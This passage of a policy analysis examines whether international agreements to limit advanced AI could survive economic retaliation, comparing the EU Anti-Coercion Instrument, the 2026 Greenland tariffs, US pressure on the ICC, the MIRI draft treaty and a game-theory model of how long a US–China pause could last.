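2. If the Commission finds coercion, it asks the Council, where national governments vote, to confirm the finding. That takes a qualified majority: at least 15 of the 27 governments, representing at least 65% of the EU's population.
3. The EU asks the other country to stop and tries to negotiate.
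4. If talks fail, the Commission can propose countermeasures, on which member states also have a say. These can include tariffs and limits on services, investment, public contracts, intellectual property rights and access to financial markets.

The Commission originally wanted to decide the second and fourth steps itself. Governments objected, partly because some feared that small members with little trade at stake would provoke Beijing if they could count on the whole EU to retaliate. That is a reasonable worry about any promise of mutual defence, including one in an AI agreement.

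The EU has not yet used the instrument. *Putting a Price on Economic Coercion*, a November 2026 Global Trade Policy Observatory (GTPO) paper by Lukas Schaupp, attributes this to the vote in the second step. GTPO compiled 27 publicly documented episodes of coercion against EU members since 2016. The broadest episode affected seven members, so even then at least eight others would have had to vote for a finding of coercion without having suffered any themselves. Twelve members do not appear in the data.

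These figures show why a majority is hard to assemble, but they don't prove that the voting rule stopped the EU. Some episodes happened before the instrument existed, and the Commission never put the others to a vote. In *Europe needs new trade tools*, Zurstrassen and Schaupp (2026) see the real constraint as political.

Schaupp proposes letting the Commission make the finding of coercion while governments keep control over countermeasures. A finding does no economic harm by itself, and an early one would show the other country that the EU was taking the threat seriously. But governments afraid to call a measure coercion would probably be more afraid to retaliate, so the reform might only postpone the deadlock. Schaupp also wants the EU to cushion the losses of members facing coercion. The Commission planned to present a "solidarity mechanism" for them in December 2026, and France and Germany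 have called for a faster way to respond to severe pressure.

### The Greenland tariffs

In January 2026 the EU came close to using the instrument against the United States. President Trump wanted Denmark to sell Greenland, its self-governing territory in the Arctic. Denmark refused, and several European countries sent small numbers of soldiers to the island to show support. On 17 January Trump announced a 10% tariff on goods from Denmark, Norway, Sweden, France, Germany, the United Kingdom, the Netherlands and Finland. The tariff would start on 1 February, rise to 25% in June and last until the United States had a deal to buy Greenland.

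Denmark's partners had taken a risk to support it, and Trump responded by threatening them too. Their support was unusually strong, probably because the threat against Denmark involved the territory of a NATO ally.

The EU already had tariffs prepared on €93 billion worth of American goods, including aircraft, cars and bourbon. It had drawn them up in 2025, then suspended them when it reached a trade deal with Washington. They would take effect in early February unless the EU extended the suspension. President Emmanuel Macron of France wanted the EU to also use the Anti-Coercion Instrument, which could have targeted American technology and financial companies. Other governments preferred to negotiate first. The European Parliament stopped work on approving the trade deal.

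On 21 January, after meeting NATO's secretary-general, Mark Rutte, in Davos, Trump announced a "framework of a future deal" on Greenland and dropped the tariffs. Rutte said they had not discussed Danish sovereignty. The EU then extended the suspension of its own tariffs.

Europe's preparations probably helped, but Trump had other reasons to retreat. The day before, the S&P 500 index of American shares had fallen about 2% in its worst day for months, and US government bonds had lost value. Trump linked the fall in shares to the dispute in his Davos speech. Some Republicans in Congress opposed the threats. The tariffs probably also depended on the emergency powers that the Supreme Court ruled out a month later. Investors were partly reacting to the prospect of European retaliation, so the effects of the markets and the EU's preparations are hard to separate.

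The EU benefited from having a list of tariffs ready, because it did not need to agree on new ones under pressure. The Anti-Coercion Instrument would have been much slower. The six EU members that Trump named have about 43% of the EU's population, and nine more governments would have had to join them just to confirm that coercion was taking place.

Trump also made resistance easier by threatening several large economies at once. A threat against Denmark alone would have been a harder test of the others' loyalty. An AI safety rule might not attract the same support even if as many large economies were threatened, because voters care much more about an ally's territory than about how developers test their models.

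### Cha's proposal for collective retaliation

The EU's instrument protects only EU members. Cha (2023), in *Collective Resilience*, proposes a wider arrangement in which countries promise to retaliate together if China punishes any one of them. He compares it to Article 5 of the NATO treaty, under which an attack on one member counts as an attack on all. The members would threaten to withhold goods that China buys mainly from them, and they would never have to do so if China believed the threat.

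To estimate how much leverage such a group would have, Cha used United Nations trade data for 2022 to find goods for which China depended on these suppliers for more than 70% of its imports. The G7 countries and Australia supplied 395 such goods, worth about $37 billion:

| Supplier | Number of goods | Value (US$ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 87 | 11.5 |
| Australia | 14 | 10.6 |
| Canada | 18 | 5.1 |
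| Japan | 124 | 5.0 |
| France | 27 | 2.5 |
| Italy | 55 | 1.2 |
| Germany | 64 | 0.8 |
| United Kingdom | 6 | 0.5 |

At a threshold of 90%, almost 160 goods remain, worth $7.5 billion.

The total is only about 1.4% of China's imports, which were worth roughly $2.7 trillion that year. But a country can depend heavily on an import it spends little on, as gallium shows, so the value of the trade doesn't determine how much losing it would hurt. Among Cha's examples, Japanese silver powder goes into solar panels, and losing it could disrupt an important industry. French brandy and Kentucky bluegrass seed, which China uses for football pitches, would be much easier to do without. Cha acknowledges that China could make some of these goods itself at a significant cost.

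CSIS's *Constricting the Means of Production*, by Alexander Holderness and Cynthia Cook, suggests a more selective threat: withholding precision machinery that Chinese factories need, most of which comes from Germany, South Korea, Japan and Taiwan. It also calls for the allies to announce in advance what would trigger a response and what the response would be. That would make the threat clearer, but the machinery makers would lose some of their best customers if the allies carried it out.

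Drezner doubts that the promise would hold. He expects Beijing to test any such group at least once, so its members could not count on deterrence to spare them the economic cost. He distrusts arguments that rely on "political will", and cites David Kang's finding that East Asian countries have kept increasing their trade with China. In a 2022 survey of Southeast Asian elites, 43% said they would choose China over the United States if forced to take a side. Drezner concedes that Cha's plan relies more on European allies, which makes it more likely to work.

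Cha had anticipated part of this criticism, warning in the essay Drezner was reviewing that countries might accept the group's protection without ever sanctioning China. He proposed that larger members set up a compensation fund and open their markets to goods that China refused. In his testimony he also limited the group to the G7 and Australia, because China could not easily coerce economies of that size one by one and most had already joined efforts against coercion. This avoids the problem of weak members by excluding them, but it leaves the countries that China most often targets without guaranteed protection. Each member would also prefer to let the others pay into the fund, a common problem with loss-sharing.

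Reynolds and Goodman object to retaliation itself. China has usually imposed only modest costs, so an equally modest response would not deter it, and a threat of a much harsher one would not be believable. China would also probably direct any escalation at the small country the group was trying to protect. They recommend compensation and new markets instead, which partners can offer without hurting their own exporters.

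The case for financial relief is convincing where the damage is small, as it was in Australia, but weaker for a supply cutoff, because money cannot replace a part that nobody else makes. Threatening a matching cutoff might work better in that case, as it seemed to when the United States restricted chip-design software during the minerals dispute of 2025.

Cha's plan also assumes that the United States would be among the defenders. Without the United States, the group's list shrinks from 395 goods to 308, worth about $26 billion. An AI coalition that Washington opposed would lose that leverage and need a separate list of goods and services that Americans cannot easily replace.

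### Who refused to give up the International Criminal Court?

The United States has twice tried to weaken countries' support for a treaty by punishing its members. The International Criminal Court (ICC), which opened in 2002, tries individuals for war crimes, crimes against humanity and genocide. The United States never joined and did not want the court to try Americans. It asked governments to sign agreements not to surrender Americans to the court, and a 2002 law cut military aid to members that refused. The law exempted NATO members and some other close allies.

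In July 2003 the United States suspended about $47 million in military aid to 35 countries that had not signed agreements promising not to surrender Americans to the International Criminal Court. Around 100 governments eventually signed, including dozens of the court's members, but more than 50 publicly refused.

In *Who Keeps International Commitments and Why?* (2007), the political scientist Judith Kelley compared the two groups and found that the court's members were more likely to refuse if they had a strong rule of law at home. She concluded that many governments refused both because they valued the court and because they felt bound to keep their promise. This suggests that a binding AI treaty could survive pressure better than a summit declaration, at least in countries where governments normally obey the law. It is hard to be sure, because governments that respect the law may also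 have been more supportive of the court from the start.

The punishment was also light, averaging less than $1.5 million for each of the 35 countries. It hurt the United States too, because American commanders lost training programmes with foreign armies. In 2006 Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice compared the policy to the United States shooting itself in the foot, and Congress had repealed the military-aid restrictions by early 2008. The EU had meanwhile discouraged countries that hoped to join it from signing, and membership was worth far more to them than the aid.

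The second American campaign has been harsher. In 2025 Washington began sanctioning the court's judges and prosecutors over its warrants for Israeli leaders and its earlier investigation of Americans in Afghanistan. In July 2026 Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced that he would press all 125 members to leave the court.

Only five countries announced their departure from the International Criminal Court in the year to September, according to *As Trump squeezes the International Criminal Court, more countries are leaving* (Quell, 2026). American pressure was clearest in Chad, whose foreign minister said that a US official had asked the country to reconsider its membership in a phone call on 23 July. Chad announced its withdrawal four days later. Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger had decided to leave in 2025, before Rubio's campaign. Their military rulers accused the court of neocolonialism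 and also had reasons to fear it. Venezuela's motives are harder to separate, because the court was investigating it while it was in the middle of US-backed political talks.

In September, Trump repeated his demand at the United Nations that countries abandon the International Criminal Court (ICC). Only Naoero, the small Pacific state formerly called Nauru, heeded it (Reuters, *Only Naoero heeds Trump’s call to abandon ICC*, 2026). Hungary had planned to leave, but its parliament voted to stay after a change of government.

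On 9 October the United States sanctioned the International Criminal Court itself and gave American companies six months to end their business with it. Rubio said Washington expected its allies to join in (Lee, 2026, *US hits International Criminal Court with sweeping sanctions*). The Dutch foreign minister promised to stand firm in the court's defence and said the six months left room for dialogue.

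The members' loyalty may not be enough to keep the court working. The court also needs banks, software and insurance, and European companies that provide these could face American penalties. CICC's *Open Letter to the European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen* (2026), from a coalition of campaign groups, warns that people who bring evidence to the court or represent victims are also at risk. It asks the EU to apply its blocking statute immediately. Reboul's *The Clock Is Ticking* (2026) makes the same request and urges the Commission to act before the six months run out.

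EU officials have been reluctant to use the blocking statute to protect the International Criminal Court from US sanctions. The EU's foreign policy chief, Kaja Kallas, called the statute a last resort in November, according to EconoTimes' *EU Seeks to Keep ICC Operating* (2026). On 4 December the justice commissioner, Michael McGrath, still gave no clear answer on whether the EU would use it, Anadolu Ajansı reported in *AB'nin UCM'yi ABD yaptırımlarından koruyacak "Engelleme Tüzüğü"ne ilişkin belirsizlik sürüyor*. McGrath pointed instead to ongoing diplomacy and a recent notice about European companies continuing to provide services to the court.

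The statute failed to keep large European firms in Iran, so it might not stop the court's bank from leaving either. But waiting is risky, because suppliers that leave before the deadline may not come back. An international AI inspectorate would face the same risk if it kept its money in a bank that needed dollars and its records on an American company's servers. Its members could protect it by arranging and testing other suppliers before it began work.

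## How would proposed AI agreements withstand retaliation?

No government has signed an agreement to limit the most capable AI models, so the only way to assess the proposals is to compare their terms with what happened to agreements in other fields. The proposals differ mainly in whether the United States and China belong, because they could do a coalition the most damage. If both belong, outsiders can do little damage, and the danger is that one of the two will leave. If neither belongs, both may punish the members. If only one belongs, the other will probably see the coalition as an alliance against it.

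### With both the United States and China inside

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, aims to stop anyone from building AI that is much smarter than humans at all mental tasks. The United States and China would be the first members of its Executive Council, which would decide by consensus.

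The draft bans training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations and requires approval for those above 10<sup>22</sup>. South Korea and China set their threshold for the most powerful systems at roughly 10<sup>26</sup> operations, a hundred times the proposed ban, according to GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026). The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train, would have been illegal. Leading developers in both countries would have to stop the work they compete on.

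Members would have 120 days to move any group of AI chips exceeding the equivalent of 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, into declared sites that inspectors can visit. Members could normally buy AI chips from one another, but would by default refuse to sell them to non-members. This resembles the Montreal Protocol's trade ban. The harm to non-members would grow over time, because AI chips last only a few years and non-members would struggle to replace them.

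MIRI, the institute behind the draft, adds other inducements in a post about countries that stay outside the agreement. Members could use the coalition's computing clusters, and richer members would help poorer ones with the costs of taking part. Members would also ban imports of AI services from non-member countries. Otherwise, companies in those countries could save money by ignoring the safety rules and undercut members' companies, which would then lobby their own governments against the agreement.

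Members would first respond to a country that pursued prohibited AI with trade restrictions, frozen assets and visa bans. The draft allows sabotage or military force as a last resort, and members promise not to retaliate against one another for using either properly. That promise does not explicitly cover the trade sanctions, so a sanctioned member could respond with sanctions of its own.

A small outsider could do little against a coalition that included the world's two largest economies. The agreement would be much weaker against its founders. Because the Council works by consensus, either superpower could apparently block a finding that it had broken the rules or an inspection of a suspected site on its territory. The other superpower would then have to rely on its own intelligence services and decide for itself how to respond. To prepare for this, the draft gives both countries all the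 information that inspectors collect.

A country that wants to leave the agreement must give 12 months' notice, during which it must hand over its large chip clusters and chipmaking machines or permanently disable them. Nobody could force a superpower to do so, and it would not need to keep many chips to reach the banned level of 10<sup>24</sup> operations. The drafters estimate that 16 H100s would get there in about two years. At the same efficiency, a data centre with 100,000 of them would take less than three hours, and would reach 10<sup>26</sup> in 12 days.

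The drafters acknowledge the problem. They point out that North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept building weapons despite UN sanctions. They also list stronger measures that they left out of the draft:

- switches that would let each superpower permanently disable the other's chips
- chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing their licences
- moving important data centres to third countries, which could confiscate them

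All three would give countries more to lose by leaving, but they would also be hard to negotiate. China summoned Nvidia in 2025 over a suspicion that its chips had a remote off switch, and the US would be unlikely to welcome a Chinese one.

Without such measures, a superpower that left the agreement would mainly risk losing supplies. China would lose foreign chips and chipmaking machines, but American and allied controls already keep it from buying the best of either. The agreement could give China more to lose by restoring its access. But a country could then join, build up its chip industry and withdraw. To guard against this, the agreement would let either superpower veto any sale of chipmaking machines. The United States depends on TSMC in Taiwan for its best AI chips and on ASML in the Netherlands for the machines that print them. But Taiwan and the Netherlands would have to cut off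 a country that could punish them severely, so the threat might not be believable.

### How long could a pause between the two last?

A stronger deterrent is that if one superpower restarted development, the other would too. That works only if the other finds out in time. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a leading country and a follower six months behind it. Both stop improving their models while continuing safety research, but either can secretly start again. Gan assigns each country a payoff for every outcome:

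| Outcome for a country | Payoff |
|---|---|
| It advances secretly and its rival does not respond in time | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 2.5 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| It waits while its rival advances | 0.6 |

Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing whatever the other does, so both race and get 1.0. Monitoring helps if it exposes a cheat early enough for the rival to restart, because the cheat then gets only the racing payoff. Suppose monitoring uncovers a secret programme at an average rate of *m* times a month and the rival has *w* months in which to respond. The chance that the cheat gets away with it is *e*<sup>−*mw*</sup>, so cheating does not pay if

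2.5 ≥ 1.0 × (1 − *e*<sup>−*mw*</sup>) + 3.2 × *e*<sup>−*mw*</sup>

This requires *mw* to be at least ln(2.2/1.5), or about 0.383. Monitoring reduces each country's payoff by 27*m*, and neither will accept a reduction larger than the 1.5 it gains from pausing instead of racing, so *m* can be at most 1.5/27, or about 0.0556. The rival therefore needs at least 0.383/0.0556 ≈ 6.9 months to respond.

A follower that starts cheating later in the pause catches up with the leader's frozen models sooner, because both countries keep installing chips and Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months. Catching up would take 12 months at the start of the pause, 8.6 months after a year and 5.7 months after two years. Once the pause has lasted 18.9 months, catching up would take less than 6.9 months, and from then on the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than the pause is worth.

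| Case | Response time needed (months) | Cooperation supportable until |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 6.9 | Month 18.9 |
| Verified joint safety research | 5.4 | Month 25.5 |
| Monitoring at half the cost | 3.4 | Month 31.8 |
| Monitoring at twice the cost | 13.8 | Never |
| Two-month delay in restarting | 8.9 | Month 10.9 |

Joint safety research makes the pause less dangerous and so more valuable, raising the payoff from 2.5 to 2.6. With cheaper monitoring, cooperation lasts until month 31.8 of the planned 36-month pause, when the pause would end before a cheater could catch up. Gan compares these results with Plan A, a scenario from the AI Futures Project in which the United States and China pause for five years, nearly twice as long as the cheaper-monitoring case allows.

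The dates are illustrative because Gan chose the payoffs and the monitoring cost without data on what governments want. The model assumes that findings are public and accurate, and that the follower always has 12 months to respond if the leader cheats. It counts the money spent on monitoring but not the secrets inspectors might learn. Two countries with equal computing power would have even less time. A follower six months behind would catch up in 4.4 months, so at the baseline cost the pause could not begin. The baseline monitoring makes cheating unprofitable, but it would expose only about a third of secret programmes in time.

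Gan models secret advances, not trade punishment, and includes no penalty after a country has broken out. Sanctions could extend the pause if they made successful cheating less attractive. If they cut its payoff from 3.2 to 2.9, for example, the response time needed under Gan's formula would fall to ln(1.9/1.5)/0.0556 ≈ 4.3 months, so cooperation could still be sustained after two years. But a government that expected a decisive lead in AI might not care about sanctions, in which case they would not extend the pause.

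Slower growth in computing power would help too. In Gan's model, cooperation ends at month 18.9 if computing power doubles every six months and at month 10.9 if it doubles every three, so slower doubling should make cooperation last longer. The MIRI draft could slow growth by letting its Council cap the number of AI chips that members make each year.

### Where US–China talks stand

Washington and Beijing are a long way from a pause, and so far they have mostly discussed keeping dangerous AI away from other people. In May 2026 US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would set up a protocol to keep the most advanced models from terrorists and other rogue actors. NUS Asia Research Institute's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* also describes them as apparently exploring guardrails against malign users. A report by the Strategic Foresight Group, a think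 tank, argues that governments with very different political systems are converging on the same four dangers, according to a Forbes article republished by GCSP, a policy centre in Geneva: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation and, more controversially, AI that its operators cannot control.

After a summit in September, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI with China and a channel for dealing with AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, while China said in its account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Bessent said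 the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks mentioned this, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026).

None of these announcements limits what American or Chinese developers may train. The MIRI draft outlines six stages leading to its agreement. The talks have reached parts of the first two, which cover joint declarations, secure communication channels and information sharing. Negotiations over a ban on large training runs would begin in the third. The economic dispute continued in the month of the Shenzhen meeting, when Washington announced further limits on Chinese access to advanced chips and Beijing threatened countermeasures.

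### With neither inside

Middle powers could start an agreement without waiting for the superpowers. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues have designed one for countries that want to stop anyone, including the United States and China, from developing superintelligence. It would take effect once the signatories had at least 20% of the world's GDP and 20% of its population.

The population requirement is much harder to meet. The EU, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia together produce well over a fifth of the world's output but have only about 760 million people, or 9% of its population. Without China, the coalition would need India or several other large developing countries, such as Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil. Most of these countries would find it harder than the rich members to absorb a loss of trade.

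Members of the agreement would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members and limit imports of their AI services. Any non-member that continued dangerous research would face tighter export controls, then targeted sanctions, then broad embargoes and finally complete economic isolation. The agreement would specify in advance what triggered each step, and all the members would act together. The designers hope that as the coalition grew, one superpower would join to isolate the other, which would then have to join too.

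The plan depends on acting early. Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could delay a superpower's AI programme by withholding chips and equipment, but the superpower would probably build its own supply chain within several years. The designers also acknowledge that economic isolation might fail once a superpower's leaders believed superintelligence was close. Those leaders might accept enormous temporary losses for a chance of permanent dominance.

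The 20% thresholds are meant to let governments show they are willing to join without bearing the costs alone or provoking a superpower too soon. But signatures are public, and Washington could threaten any country thinking of signing, as it threatened governments before the shipping vote, when no charge was in force.

A critic of the plan argued that it assumes members will absorb retaliation together, while the United States can pressure each one separately and make leaving early attractive. One of the plan's designers called this a good point and said they had not had time to address it in the first version. They suggested very heavy penalties for members that defect, but thought the coalition would depend on leaders being convinced that superintelligence threatened their countries' survival.

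Countries that act together do not automatically share the losses from retaliation. If ten countries restricted American AI services on the same day, the United States could still impose all of its retaliatory tariffs on one of them.

Penalties for defectors would give that member a reason to stay, but they would have to be severe. In the earlier example of a ten-member coalition, belonging was worth 1 to each country and a retaliator could inflict a loss of 8. The penalty for leaving would have to exceed 7 to keep a member that bore the loss alone. That country would suffer badly whatever it did, and others might refuse to join an agreement that could trap them too. Its partners might also hesitate to punish a country for giving in to threats. If all ten shared the loss equally, none would need a penalty to stay. Penalties would make more sense for members that refused to bear their share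 of the loss.

Nagy, in *Why Defection Undermines Coalition Against U.S. Economic Pressure*, doubts that middle powers can resist Washington together. He argues that Japan, South Korea, Australia and Canada failed to cooperate against American tariff threats because each was tempted to abandon the others, and he describes this failure as a "structural impossibility". The temptation is real, but European governments stayed largely united over Greenland, with retaliatory tariffs ready, so "impossibility" is too strong. An AI coalition would need a similar plan in place before the first threat.

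### With one superpower inside

A US-led bloc that included Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea would control nearly all the best AI chips and the machines that make them. If the bloc used that control to keep chips from China, Beijing would probably respond as it has before, by requiring licences for mineral exports, forbidding firms to comply with the restrictions and bringing antitrust cases against chipmakers.

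America's partners would bear much of that cost. *The Alliance Tax*, a China Focus essay on South Korea, Vietnam and Canada, argues that American technology controls impose burdens that partner countries neither invited nor fully control, and predicts that these will encourage them to hedge between the superpowers. The United States could compensate its partners, but it has recently been imposing tariffs on them.

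The United States would also have to decide whether to restrain its own developers while China's carried on. If it paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months, according to the MIRI draft. Gan estimates 12 months, because a follower learns much from the leader and slows as it runs out of things to copy. By then the United States would have to restart or lose its lead, and its partners would know this when they joined.

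Slowing down could be worse than pausing if the rule were badly designed. In Gan's scenario, an unrestrained race has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. Capping the monthly risk from the leader's models raised that chance to 97%, because the cap slowed the leader late in development and gave the follower time to reach the most dangerous stage too. Fixing the leader's use of computing power at 5% for improving models and 25% for safety research lowered the chance to 41%. The 80% reflects pessimistic assumptions about AI, so the comparison between the two rules is more informative than the percentages. It suggests that a bloc without China should focus on safety research early instead of relying on strict limits at the end.

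A US-led bloc might gain more time by guarding its research than by restricting chips. In Gan's model, halving the rate at which the follower learned from the leader added 2.9 months to the follower's catch-up time, while halving the growth of the follower's research capacity added 1.3 months. Better security would also give Beijing less reason to retaliate, since it would not reduce China's existing trade.

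A Chinese-led bloc would control different chokepoints. China could withhold rare earths and gallium from chipmakers that supply the United States, but China has no substitute for ASML's machines or TSMC's best factories. Washington has threatened tariffs over European digital laws whose wording treats all companies alike, so it would be even less likely to accept rules written under Chinese leadership. It could impose tariffs and cut members off from American chips, cloud services and AI models, so few American allies would risk joining.

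The excluded superpower might fear much more than lost trade. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* describes an argument that starts from the premise that China expects to be almost completely disempowered if the United States alone develops superintelligence. A government that believed this would accept far larger economic losses than in a normal trade dispute. A bloc could reduce this fear by offering its rival membership on equal terms from the start. Amodei's three-step proposal instead leaves authoritarian states until the last step.

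### Is a treaty the right tool?

Some critics think the United States should not join any such agreement. In *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, McBride and Thierer (2025) expect authoritarian governments to cheat or stay out, and think American restraint would only help those governments catch up. They would prefer that the United States protect itself by staying ahead. They also argue that AI is harder to inspect than nuclear weapons, because inspectors would need deep access to models and data that companies and governments want to keep secret.

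McBride and Thierer go too far when they say that such agreements "will never bind illiberal nations". The Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to inspections of sites where it had made medium-range missiles, and inspectors made hundreds of visits in the first years of a later treaty on long-range missiles. Their claim has some support, though, since the United States left the 1987 treaty in 2019 and accused Russia of breaking it.

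Their point about access is a serious objection to the MIRI draft. Inspectors can count chips and measure a data centre's power use without seeing a developer's secrets, but the draft also requires developers to show them all the code and data for any training run above 10<sup>22</sup> operations. However, trying to stay ahead can also provoke retaliation. The United States has tried to keep its lead partly through export controls, and China responded with restrictions on minerals.

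In *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced during the intelligence explosion?*, published by the research group Forethought, Davidson also expects the United States to lead and advises its allies to bargain with it. Countries such as Britain, Japan and South Korea would offer chips, sites for data centres and diplomatic support in return for guaranteed access to American models. They would need an alternative in case the United States refused. Davidson thinks China is the only credible one, so they would have to be willing to sell it chips and chipmaking machines instead.

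Bargaining would provoke less retaliation than a safety rule, provided nobody had to carry out the threat to sell chips to China instead. Davidson concedes that such sales are well outside what governments currently consider. The US is already pressing the Netherlands to sell China less, so a hint that the Dutch might sell more could provoke the punishment the plan is supposed to avoid.

The plan would also do little to slow AI development, since a steady supply of chips and foreign customers would help American developers move faster. Davidson wants middle powers to demand a pause if the United States appears to be heading for global dominance, but he expects that the United States might refuse. By then, middle powers would depend more on American AI and would find it harder to insist.

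### Which safeguards does each design have?

A coalition is more likely to survive retaliation if it shares losses, withholds something valuable from outsiders, waits for enough members before it starts and protects the companies that carry out its rules. Each design provides only some of this:

| Design | Loss-sharing | Benefits withheld from outsiders | Activation threshold | Protection for firms |
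|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | Help with the costs of taking part, but not with retaliation | AI chips, chipmaking machines and shared computing power | None, but it needs both superpowers from the start | Import ban on outsiders' AI services |
| Middle-power agreement | Joint penalties, meant to spread retaliation | Members' AI hardware and software, and access to their markets | 20% of world GDP and population | Import limits on outsiders' AI services |
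| Bloc with one superpower | Depends on what its leader will pay | Chips if American-led, minerals if Chinese-led | Could start with existing allies | Depends on the leader, which cannot stop its rival's penalties |

The MIRI draft would protect developers better than the table suggests. Each member has to ban large training runs by law, which would give developers a good defence against domestic antitrust cases. With China as a member, chipmakers would also face fewer conflicting orders.

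Firms in a middle-power coalition would be much more exposed. South Korea's SK Hynix, for example, might have to stop selling Nvidia the memory that goes into its AI chips. Limiting imports of foreign AI services would not make up for the lost sales, because SK Hynix sells memory. ASML could lose customers in both superpowers. The coalition's leverage comes from a few companies like these, and they would lose the most when it was used. They would have strong reason to lobby their governments to leave the coalition unless the other members compensated them as well.
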